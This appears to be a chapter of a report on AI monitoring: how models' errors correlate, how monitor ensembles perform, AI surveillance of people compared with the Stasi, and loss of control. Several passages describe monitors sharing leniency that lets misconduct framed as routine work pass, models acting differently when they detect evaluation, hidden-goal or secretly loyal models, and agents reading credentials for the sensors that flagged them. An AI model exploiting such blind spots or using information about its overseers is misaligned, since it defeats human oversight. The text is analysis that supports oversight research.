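Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards that keep models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option on questions both got wrong.

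When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance, and every pair matched more often than chance.

More accurate models matched more often. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two Helm models of average accuracy from different developers match about 60% of the time. This rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate, whereas sharing a developer adds only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points and sharing a developer adds 7.

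Accurate models might share errors for fairly innocent reasons. The questions they still get wrong may be those with one very tempting wrong option. The answer key may also be wrong. Suppose it is wrong for 3 questions in 100, and two models both give the true answers to those and are marked wrong. The key then accounts for 3 of the 40 errors of a model that scores 60%, but 3 of the 10 errors of a model that scores 90%. Strong models would therefore seem to share more of their errors even if their real mistakes were as varied as those of weaker models.

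A company also can't use the 60% figure to estimate how often a second monitor will miss what the first one missed. A monitor that either raises an alert or stays silent can be wrong about a bad transcript in only one way, so two monitors that both miss it always agree. The company would instead need to measure how often both monitors miss the same transcripts.

### Correcting for accuracy

An older measure, error consistency, addresses this. It starts from the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong. Two accurate models will often both be right by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂:

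expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each 90% accurate should agree on 82% of cases by chance. If they agree on 91%, they are 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so their error consistency is 0.5. For two monitors with the same hit rate, error consistency on the bad cases alone equals the correlation between their misses.

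*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapted the measure for questions with several options. The adapted version, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its final choice.

For each question, observed agreement in CAPA is the chance that an answer drawn from one model's probabilities matches an answer drawn from the other's. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and the other gives them 51% and 49%. Comparing only their final choices would show complete disagreement. In CAPA, their agreement is 0.49 × 0.51 + 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.5, because both models are close to undecided.

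To calculate expected agreement, CAPA imagines two independent models that give the right answer average probabilities p₁ and p₂, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1).

With four options and an average probability of 0.8 on the correct answer for both models, the expected agreement between independent models is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.80, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means that they agree less often.

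Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. This makes it less likely that the trend comes simply from accurate models agreeing on right answers. But errors in the answer key would also raise CAPA, and newer models have replaced those in both studies.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) provides more recent evidence about copies of one model. Models had to infer what their teammates were doing in cooperative tasks, such as which convention a partner was following in the card game Hanabi. GPT-5.4-mini misread a teammate 32% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11%. The chance that three copies of a model all misread the same teammate fell much less, from 16% with GPT-5.4-mini to 9% with Opus 5.5. So when one copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong, all three were wrong about half the time, but with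 Opus 5.5 it was about four times in five.

The better model made fewer errors, but every copy made a larger share of them. A company that upgrades its monitor may therefore get less benefit from running extra copies than before. This result doesn't show that current models from different developers are becoming more alike.

### Sixteen models as monitors

The most direct test of monitors is Apollo Research's July 2026 comparison, in which 16 models scored 2,904 coding transcripts for five kinds of failure: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions and broader safety or security problems. A model's residual on each transcript was the reference score minus the model's score. If two models' residuals are correlated, the models tend to score the same transcripts too high or too low.

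The correlation between residuals reached 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern, so models from the same developer do not always share errors. By the formula for the effective number of monitors, two monitors with a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

Combining models from different developers worked better than running one model again. The best ensembles of two and three models always mixed developers, and averaging two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. But the improvement over the best single models was small. Claude Opus 4.8's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. Adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average error fell from 0.90 points for GPT-5.5 alone to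 0.82 for the best trio. Apollo Research chose and scored these ensembles on the same data, so the gains would probably be smaller on new transcripts.

Two of the transcripts show how a mixed ensemble helps and how it can go wrong. One is the unrequested production run described earlier. In the other, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, which was minor because tokens of that type are public by design.

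| Transcript | Reference | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production pipeline | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Public token | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3.7 |

With the threshold at 7, GPT-5.5 alone flags both transcripts, giving one hit and one false alarm. The average flags neither, so it avoids the false alarm but misses the hit. Lowering the threshold to 5 for the average would get both right. Averaging produces fewer extreme scores, so a company that replaces one monitor with an averaged trio needs to choose a new threshold.

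Models from different companies shared some kinds of leniency. Claude models often identified a violation but discounted it if the session looked like internal development work. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended not to flag violations in work that looked authorised, and GPT-5.4 Mini also discounted violations heavily because of their context. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did this least. An agent whose misconduct looks like routine work might therefore get past monitors from all three developers, depending on which models are used.

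The models were also less accurate on similar kinds of failure. Nearly all of them scored deletions more accurately than other failures, and most did worst on ignored instructions. As Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies, they will tend to fail together on the hard cases even if their developers work independently.

### When models write the reference scores

Because models also settled Apollo Research's reference scores, the test is partly circular.

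An error in the reference affects every monitor's residual. If the reference score is 8 when it should be 5, three monitors that correctly answer 5 will appear 3 points too lenient. Their residuals will be correlated even though none of them made a mistake. A similar problem affects another result from Kim and colleagues, who had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. Residuals from different companies' models had a correlation of about 0.65, but an odd human rating would shift all the models' residuals in the same direction.

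Circularity can also hide shared errors. If the reference models and the monitors all overlook the same harm, they will all give the transcript a low score and the residuals will be close to zero, so a blind spot common to every developer's models would look like good performance. Apollo Research reduced this risk by telling the reference models which failure it had inserted, but those models could still underrate its severity or miss some other failure in the transcript.

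The reference pipeline may also skew the comparison between a single model and a mixed ensemble, because it used several models. If those models came from different developers, a mixed ensemble would resemble the reference more closely than a single model does, even if it was no closer to the truth.

People agreed with 99 of the 100 reference scores they checked, which gives some reassurance that the references are accurate. If the references were wrong for 5% of transcripts, a random check of 100 would find at most one error only about 4% of the time. But Apollo Research kept revising the pipeline until it reached that level of agreement, so the true error rate may be higher than the check suggests. A stronger test would have people score a few hundred transcripts without seeing any model's verdict, then use their scores as the references.

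### A flawed benchmark that two models approved

*The Oversight Gap* describes a case in which agreement between models was misleading. Xu's tests of leaked customer data needed pairs of values, such as two delivery addresses, one belonging to the customer and the other to somebody else. For the test to be fair, nothing about the values could hint at which one was the customer's. Xu first wrote 40 pairs by hand and asked two leading language models to check them, and both models approved all 40.

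They were wrong. In 28 of the pairs, one value was clearly larger, later or of a higher tier, and in 25 of those that value belonged to the other customer. If the direction had been random, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about once in 36,000 tries. A monitor could therefore beat chance by flagging large values, even if it couldn't recognize a leak.

Xu rebuilt the test to decide at random which value belonged to whom, and three findings no longer held. A model that had seemed impossible to help reached 79%. Reasoning had seemed to make monitors worse, but that result reversed. Models that had seemed to reach 90% when given the customer's true value dropped to 68.2%, because they had partly been relying on the size of the values.

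Each of the 40 pairs looks plausible by itself, and the bias appears only when someone counts across all of them. A third model asked the same question might well have approved them too. A simple statistical test found the problem because it examined something different, and the 20-line program outscored all the language models in one of Xu's later tests for the same reason. A second monitor of a different kind, such as a short program or a check of network traffic, may therefore add more than a second language model, if someone knows what it should check.

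### Are people's errors less alike?

One recent comparison suggests that models' errors are far more alike than people's. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether an event would happen by a certain date. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.

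The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise. By the formula for the effective number, they are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for any number of models at that correlation.)

The two figures measure different things. An outcome of 0 or 1 adds a large shared error to every forecast, however good it is. If two people both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, both have an error of −0.5 when it lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither person has misjudged anything.

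Suppose that an event has true probability p, and each forecaster reports p plus an independent misjudgement with standard deviation s. The correlation between their errors is

p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p) + s²].

With p at 0.5 and s at 0.1, the correlation is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. So two forecasters whose misjudgements are unrelated would show a higher correlation than Spiro found. The correlation is even higher for more accurate forecasters, because their s is smaller.

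The published figures allow a rough correction, because subtracting one model's error from another's cancels out the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. The standard deviation of that difference was about 24 percentage points for GPT-4o and Claude, and about 29 points for the other two pairs. If the models acted as a single oracle, their forecasts would differ much less.

The variance of a model's errors averaged about 0.16, of which a typical pair of models shared about 0.125. The shared part came partly from the models' misjudgement and partly from the unpredictability of the events. The Metaculus crowd was much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084. If all of the crowd's error came from unpredictability, subtracting 0.084 from both variance figures leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' misjudgements. If the unpredictable part was 0.11,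 the correlation is about 0.3.

The higher value is possible because the crowd could follow the news while a question was open, but the models received only the question and its background. However, the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, which would make those events predictable for them. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked, but leaving them out barely changed the correlation. The models seem to share misjudgements, but the correlation between those misjudgements is probably well below 0.77.

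The human range also has problems. Spiro took it from a 2014 paper by the psychologists Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick instead of calculating it from the Metaculus questions. Their earlier draft, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), uses about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists, and neither set consists of answers to yes-or-no questions.

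Even these data suggest that people's errors are more strongly correlated than 0.1 to 0.3. When Mannes and colleagues averaged everybody's estimates, the error was 37% smaller than the average person's. For the economists, it was 21% smaller. Averaging a large crowd's estimates removes nearly all of the independent error and leaves the shared part, so the remaining error is roughly the individual error times the square root of the correlation. The remaining 63% and 79% therefore imply correlations of about 0.4 and 0.6. If the correlation were 0.1 to 0.3, averaging would have cut the error by 45 to 68%. These are rough calculations, but the correlation for the economists, who, like the models, were forecasting uncertain events, is fairly close to 0.77.

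The models' forecasts may also be alike because their training data includes the same human forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that questions on prediction sites often stay open for a long time, so the crowd's predictions can end up in a model's training data. But the three models can't simply have copied the Metaculus crowd, because their squared errors were about twice as large as the crowd's.

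Beaumaster and Schrater offer a better comparison, since they also measured shared failure in people. In trios of top forecasters, all three failed on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their failures were independent. The expected figure for three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 was also 0.15%, so individual error rates were about the same, but all three copies failed in 9% of cases. By this measure, three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and three copies to about 1.1. The tasks were different, however. The real gap may also be larger, because forecasters fail together when an unlikely event happens. A trio of models from three developers, rather than copies of one model, might fall somewhere in between.

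### Blind spots that people share

People who work together can develop the same blind spots. In the human data that Beaumaster and Schrater analysed, teammates shared errors, but people who had only received the same training did not. One likely explanation is that teammates see each other's reasoning and conclusions, so one person's mistake can spread to the rest of the team. If two guards discuss a case before either has written anything down, they may catch little more than one guard would alone.

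Shared training can matter. Professional training teaches people what to look for and what to ignore, as with the fingerprint analysts who missed the gorilla and the ophthalmologists who missed the iron toxicity. Another ophthalmologist with the same training and question would probably be a poor safeguard, but someone asking an open-ended question might notice the toxicity at once.

People and models may share some cultural biases because models learn from what people write. Spiro compared their average errors in five subject areas. Before the release of ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 percentage points, and so did the models. Across the five areas, the correlation between human and model bias was 0.87. Spiro takes this as a sign that models inherited people's biases.

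That may be true, but the evidence is thin. The crowd's technology figure comes from only 16 questions, and without technology the correlation falls to about 0.55. The shared outcomes are again a problem, because if fewer technology events happened than anyone could reasonably have expected, the crowd and the models would both seem to have overestimated them. For questions settled after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28, which Spiro says could be noise.

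A monitor can also pick up human blind spots more directly, from the labels that people write for its training. The image classifiers described earlier learned part of their labellers' reluctance to report rare targets. If a company trains its monitor on its reviewers' judgements and then asks the same reviewers to check it, the check is least likely to reveal the reviewers' own blind spots.

### People and AI together

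The strongest evidence that a person and an AI system can work well together comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, one radiologist read them all, and a second read only those with the highest scores. These radiologists could also see where the software had marked suspicious areas.

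Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the group with AI and 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists did 44% less reading with AI. False alarm rates were almost the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without. The latest results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cover interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The hit rate, or the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

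The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI group did not do meaningfully worse. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Detecting more of these cancers raises the measured hit rate without reducing the number of misses noticed within two years.

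Even so, one radiologist with AI did at least as well as two radiologists for most women. This fits the idea that people and software make different mistakes, but the trial can't prove it. The software may be a better second reader, or it may have helped by sending difficult cases to two people. Researchers could separate these explanations by having each radiologist and the software judge the same mammograms independently, then counting the cancers that both missed.

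Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision, as monitors do. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

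A team can be worse than its best member. Suppose an AI monitor catches 90% of bad transcripts, a person catches 70%, and their misses are independent. If either can raise an alert, together they catch 97%. If the person makes the final decision, and follows her own judgement half the time and the AI's the other half without knowing which is right, they catch 80%, which is less than the AI would catch alone. Letting either raise an alert avoids this loss, but adds the person's false alarms to the AI's.

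The misses also stop being independent if the person sees the AI's verdict first, as the radiologists in the automation-bias experiment did. The person and the AI then begin to miss the same things, when they could have caught each other's misses.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram and could find a cancer even if the software gave it a low score. This advantage is hard to reproduce with transcripts, because reviewers of coding agents mostly see only the flagged ones. They can't catch what the monitor misses, even if their judgment differs from the monitor's.

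## What changes when AI monitors watch people?

Most of the AI monitors described so far read the work of coding agents, where a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to check. When a monitor watches people, a false alarm can get someone fired or held overnight at a police station. People also have an interest in not being watched at all, so a monitor that catches more isn't automatically an improvement.

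### When reading needed staff

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, shows how much labour it took to watch a population before machines could read text. According to the BStU, which kept the Stasi's files until 2021, the ministry had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1988 and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, who secretly informed on the people around them. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informers for 1989, in a country of 16 million. According to *The Stasi*, a history of the ministry, about one in fifty adults worked for it in any given year of the 1970s and 1980s.

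Letters were fairly easy to intercept. Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's documents, describes staff in postal uniforms who worked in secret rooms at all 15 of the country's letter-sorting offices and filtered the mail by set criteria. Machines opened the letters and resealed them. Bugging a flat took more preparation, often including a break-in, and a running tap could ruin the recording. Even when the recording was clear, staff had to write a verbatim or summary report for the unit that had ordered it, according to Stasi-Mediathek.

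In the early 1980s the Stasi's telephone-surveillance department lacked the staff and equipment to carry out its orders within East Germany. According to Stasi-Mediathek, in 1983 the ministry restricted the department to wired telephone calls inside the country and gave its work against the West to another department.

A rough calculation shows how much a language model could lower the cost of mass surveillance. Suppose each of East Germany's 13 million adults had produced half an hour of recorded conversation a day. Listening to it all would have taken 6.5 million hours a day, or about 810,000 people on eight-hour shifts, which is nine times the Stasi's full-time staff. At 4 cents per transcript, the lowest price in the earlier comparison of models as monitors, a model could read everything for $520,000 a day, or about $190 million a year, plus the cost of turning speech into text. At $25,000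 a year per employee, the Stasi's full-time payroll would have been about $2.3 billion a year.

A model can read only what somebody has recorded. Much of that recording now happens without a secret police, because phones, employers and shops keep records for other purposes.

### Documented uses and forecasts

The documented uses of AI to monitor people are much narrower than a model that reads everything about everyone. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems deployed in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. These systems include US cameras that read number plates, British police vans with live face recognition, and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data on individuals to flag people for the police.

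Sania and colleagues found similar weaknesses in democracies and autocracies. Police reused data that other parts of government had collected, regulation left gaps, and some systems encoded traits that identify vulnerable groups. Their study can't show how common these problems are, because they chose six cases with enough public documentation and outsiders can't see the parts of these systems that are secret.

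A few reported cases also involve language models. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) describes accounts that OpenAI traced to China and banned in February 2025. Their users had ChatGPT debug code for a tool meant to find human-rights protests through social media and pass the results to Chinese authorities. In this case, ChatGPT helped build a monitoring tool rather than monitoring people itself.

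Investigations into a US strike on a school in Iran in February 2026 reported that the military's Maven system included a language model for searching and summarising intelligence reports. Hussain cautions that it is unclear how much anyone used the model.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him alone, which would make surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents much easier. They say this would take AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when they wrote. Models have improved a lot since then, but the forecast concerns systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can replace soldiers. Sorting a nation's messages by political opinion doesn't require AI that capable, so the surveillance part of the forecast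 could come true well before the rest.

### Nobody has to choose whom to watch

A police force with few people to read messages or listen to calls has to suspect someone before it starts watching them. The Stasi's listeners worked on orders from other units, so somebody had to pick a target first. An AI model that reads everything finds suspects by reading, so people who never drew attention to themselves are no longer protected from scrutiny.

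Monitoring can be fairer when an AI reads everybody's records. A guard who expects trouble from young men in hoods will watch them more closely, and so find more trouble among them than among others who behave no better. Reading everybody's records removes this bias in who gets watched, although the model's scores may reintroduce it. Reading them all can also catch crimes that no one suspected, such as fraud by a trusted accountant.

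The disadvantage is the number of false alarms. Hussain mentions SKYNET, an older American programme that analysed metadata (records about calls and messages, rather than their content) from 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate who had links to terrorism. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, which would be excellent for most monitors, would flag about 55,000 harmless people among that many. As with the agents' sessions, most alerts are false when real cases are this rare.

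A company that gets too many false alarms has a good reason to raise its alert threshold, since it pays for the time spent reading them. A government that doesn't mind harassing innocent people has much less reason to do so. It can deny travel permits to all 55,000 people it flagged without reading anything further, and they suffer for its mistakes. Checking alerts properly still takes staff, but staffing now limits surveillance only where a court, a law or a public outcry makes the authorities check before they act.

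People may also change what they say. Sania and colleagues refer to the panopticon, an imagined prison whose inmates can't tell whether a guard is watching them and so behave as though he always is. An East German who posted a rude letter about the government could hope that nobody would pick it out for inspection. If a model reads every letter, the writer can't expect to be missed, so the safest course is not to write anything rude about the government.

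### Records that outlast the rules

*The Stasi and the HV A* (Spiekermann, 2014) recounts how journalists comparing the Stasi with America's National Security Agency pointed out that the Stasi did not delete information and could use it for any purpose. It could therefore hold a letter sent to a cousin in Hamburg in 1965 against the writer in 1980.

Paper files offered some protection because they were slow to search. A clerk could look up a name in an index, but to find everyone who had joked about the party leader, staff would have had to reread the files. A language model can do that as soon as someone writes the question. Anthropic ran this kind of search on 481 million old transcripts to look for signs of a break-in, though it was checking its own models rather than the public.

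Re-reading becomes more worrying when the rules change. A government might ban an organisation in 2036 and ask a model to find everyone who praised it in 2026, when praising it was legal. Few legal systems would openly punish people for that earlier praise. But being flagged can still affect a job application, a visa or a tax inspection, where nobody has to give a reason.

Each new question also gives a harmless person another chance of being flagged. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% and an agency searches its archive for 50 different things, the probability that it wrongly flags a given person at least once is

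1 − 0.99^50 = 39%,

assuming that the errors are independent. They probably aren't. Someone with a sarcastic style or an unusual hobby may set off one search after another, so the false alarms would fall on fewer people but hit them repeatedly. An official who sees the same name come up in eight searches may well take this as eight pieces of evidence.

East Germany's Stasi files were also later used to judge the informers, under rules that did not exist when they informed. In late 1989 and early 1990 protesters occupied Stasi offices, where citizens' committees secured the files. A law that came into force at the end of 1991 let people apply to see what the Stasi had collected about them, and let certain employers and public bodies ask whether somebody had worked for it.

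Deleting old records would have protected both the people the Stasi watched and the Stasi itself. Its foreign espionage department destroyed many of its files, which made much of what it did harder to establish. One compromise is to delete surveillance material after a fixed time but keep a record of who searched for whom and why, which a court or a journalist would need to hold the watchers to account.

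### When every institution makes the same mistake

A person turned down by one employer can usually try another, but this helps only if the second employer judges differently. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use language models to choose among applicants. The firms all had the same job description. Each ranked real CVs with a model picked at random from a set of 20, then interviewed the top quarter of its ranking.

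If n firms choose independently of one another, an applicant's chance of getting no interview anywhere is

(1 − 0.25)^n.

If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation, about 20% got none, roughly the share that five or six firms choosing independently would have rejected.

If these firms had all used one model, they would all have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and rejected the other 75%. Exclusion was somewhat higher when every firm used a model from the same developer, or when they all chose from the newest models, but these effects were small compared with that of sharing a single model.

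The comparison with 0.3% makes the models look worse than they are, because firms in that baseline choose at random. Twenty careful human recruiters would also agree that some applicants are unsuitable, and Kim and colleagues accept that some exclusion may be justified for this reason. The simulation included no human recruiters, so it can't show whether models exclude more people than recruiters do.

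Shared screening may even leave applicants better off on average. In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, one at each firm. When all the firms used one model, they wanted the same people first. Those people chose the jobs they liked best, and the remaining firms moved down the list. Every arrangement filled all 30 jobs, but hired applicants came closest to their first choice when the firms shared a model.

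When firms shared a model, sending many applications also mattered less. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used one model. This helps people who don't have time to send many applications. Firms did less well when a single model, picked at random, did all the ranking, because the applicants whom people had rated highest were less likely to be hired. Firms did best with the latest models from different developers, even though these made more similar choices than models picked at random.

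This average includes only applicants who found a job. Half of all applicants find no job under any arrangement, but if firms share a model, the same half will tend to find none next year. The argument also depends on firms having jobs to fill. If a firm's preferred applicants go elsewhere, it returns to those it passed over. But a bank that screens customers for fraud has no quota to meet, so it never returns to the people it refused.

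Suppose that 20 banks each wrongly refuse 1% of honest applicants.

| The banks' monitors | Refused by at least one bank | Refused by all 20 | Average refusals per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 18% | practically nobody | 0.2 |
| Copies of one monitor | 1% | 1% | 0.2 |

Both rows have the same total number of wrong refusals. Independent monitors inconvenience 18% of honest applicants, but nearly all of them can open an account at another bank. Copies of one model affect only 1%, but shut them out of banking altogether. That seems much worse, because being refused by all 20 banks is far more than 20 times as bad as being refused by one. The people shut out need a way to appeal to somebody who doesn't rely on the same model.

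Uniform screening also has the advantage of being easier to test for bias than individual judgement. A landlord who dislikes foreign surnames can reject applicants for that reason without admitting it, perhaps even to himself. With copies of one model, a tester can submit the same application under two different surnames a thousand times and compare the scores, which is impossible with a landlord. New York City already requires companies to audit the algorithms they use for hiring, although Kim and colleagues note that there has been little research on what happens when several firms share one.

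A shared standard is an improvement only if it is fair or someone corrects it. A prejudiced model affects applicants everywhere it is used, while a prejudiced landlord affects only his own. An audit changes little if the owner wants the bias, as with the systems Sania and colleagues describe, which were designed to encode the traits of vulnerable groups.

### People who refuse to watch

The Stasi's need for staff limited its reach and made it depend on the cooperation of a great many people. Davidson and colleagues argue that this dependence is a general check on power. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse. A watcher can warn the person he is watching, leak the files to a newspaper, or leave something out of a report.

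A secret is easier to keep when fewer people know it. If each employee independently has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking in a given year, an organisation with 91,000 employees has about a 60% chance of at least one leak that year. At the same rate, a team of 100 engineers running an AI monitor has a 0.1% chance. The rate is invented, and people who work together influence one another, so their chances of leaking wouldn't be fully independent.

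East Germany's border guards show both how this check works and how weak it can be. Münkel reports in *Staatssicherheit und Grenze* that more than 300 of them deserted and fled the country between 13 August 1961, when the state sealed the border in Berlin, and the end of that year. Because guards deserted, the Stasi had to watch them too, and as early as the 1950s it had about one informer for every ten men in their units. The guards' unreliability made a lot of extra work for the state but did not open the border, and successful crossings fell to 160 in 1985. The Stasi also found enough people to open letters, search flats and intimidate dissidents for nearly four decades.

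Discretion can also do harm. An officer who can overlook a dissident's letter can also overlook a friend's crime, look up a former girlfriend's address, or sell what he finds. An AI monitor has no friends or former partners to give it a personal motive for abuse. It can also keep a complete list of what it searched for and who asked, which makes abuse by its users easier to prove. But human checks on the AI systems that Sania and colleagues studied sometimes failed because users did not follow the safeguards, so human oversight does not guarantee protection either.

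Where courts and newspapers function, everyday abuse of discretion may well be the bigger problem, and a consistent AI monitor whose use is well documented could reduce it. But when a government wants to persecute people, a human monitor who chooses not to report them may be their last protection.

Models can also refuse, if their developers train them to. Hussain sent ChatGPT 55 plainly worded surveillance requests between March and May 2026 and got substantive help with 33 of them (60%). Some could have been ordinary technical work, such as a face-recognition system with several cameras, but another asked for a covert network of microphones in a flat. Hussain warns that the requests were not a representative sample, so the 60% does not show how often ChatGPT helps in general. Still, ChatGPT often helped without being tricked, and it rarely mentioned the rules or suggested a less intrusive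 alternative.

Each Stasi employee had a conscience, so a few could refuse while the rest carried on. Copies of an AI model share one disposition, so if training makes the model refuse reliably, every copy refuses, which no secret police has ever faced from its staff. Training that makes the model comply leaves no reluctant minority to leak anything. The check on power therefore moves from the people who do the watching to the people who train the model.

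Developers can also act against particular customers, as OpenAI did when it banned the accounts in 2025. To enforce a limit on surveillance this way, a company has to monitor its own customers. A ban also can't stop anyone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write limits into their models and their government contracts. They also recommend that governments buy important systems from several suppliers, because if one developer's model complied with an illegal order, another's might refuse. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. Buying from several suppliers also helps less if models from different developers tend to go wrong on the same requests, as they do on exam questions.

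### When does surveillance become a loss of control?

A minister who uses an AI monitor against his opponents is misusing it and may do enormous harm, but the monitor is doing what he wants. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes loss of control as a state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. Surveillance would contribute to loss of control if the AI system used what it saw of its overseers to escape their control.

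An AI system that could read its overseers' messages might learn when they plan to test it, who distrusts it, and which reviewers are careless at certain times. It might also find embarrassing information about the person who decides whether to replace it. Some monitors already read a little of what a company's staff write, because the transcripts of its coding agents include employees' instructions.

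To use information against its overseers, a monitor would also need aims that conflict with theirs and a way to act on what it learned. A monitor that starts every transcript with an empty context window, and can produce only a score and a reason, can't build a file on a reviewer. The most it can do is mislead people about the transcript in front of it. An agent that keeps notes, searches the company's email and sends messages could do far more. Lack of memory makes a monitor miss a theft spread over two sessions, but it is also a safeguard. A company that gives its monitor a memory should weigh the extra misconduct it would catch against this risk.

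Some cases fall between misuse and loss of control. Davidson and colleagues warn of secret loyalties, where somebody builds an AI system that covertly serves one person while appearing to serve an institution. Such a monitor might ignore that person's messages and flag those of rivals. That person, rather than the institution, would control the monitor, and every office that used a copy would have the same hidden problem. Researchers have built experimental models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it, though these are far from a secretly loyal monitor inside a government.

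People can also lose control of an AI monitor that has no hidden aim. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues repeat computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, where an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. If an agency arrests whomever its monitor flags and nobody reads the evidence, the monitor in effect decides who gets arrested. Doctors who override drug warnings out of habit similarly fail to judge each alert, but they reject the alerts instead of accepting them.

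Published threat models contain little about AI systems that watch their overseers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. The list does not include access to information about overseers, although such access would help a system with several of these behaviours. The closest item is manipulation, which they define to include finding vulnerable users and manipulating human operators. Both are easier for a system that can read people's messages.

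Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) covers the narrower danger that AI systems used to develop new AI pass on their misalignment to their successors. It considers only routes in which the AI system itself acts, and it assumes that the system works on AI research, is highly capable, and tends to pursue conflicting goals covertly. A police monitor that reads citizens' messages is outside this scope. A research agent with access to its developers' email could be within it, though that access is not one of the paper's three assumptions about the system.

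The evidence is limited. In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist", although each of their seven warning signs had appeared in experiments, research or deployed products. The most relevant finding they mention is that AI systems can change their behaviour when they detect that they are being evaluated. In a small way, these systems are acting on information about their overseers, but they get it from clues in the test, not from watching the people who run it.

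Five months later, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had flagged them. This shows that agents can come across the means of watching their overseers without anyone deciding to give it to them, though reading a credential falls far short of using it to follow what a security team sees.

Companies can take some simple precautions without waiting for better evidence, by keeping test plans, the security team's messages and discussions about replacing the AI monitor out of anything it reads. But if someone on the security team stole secrets, the monitor would never see the evidence. A person would have to watch that team, with the same limits on time and attention that made an AI monitor attractive.

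## What changes when AI monitors watch other AI systems?

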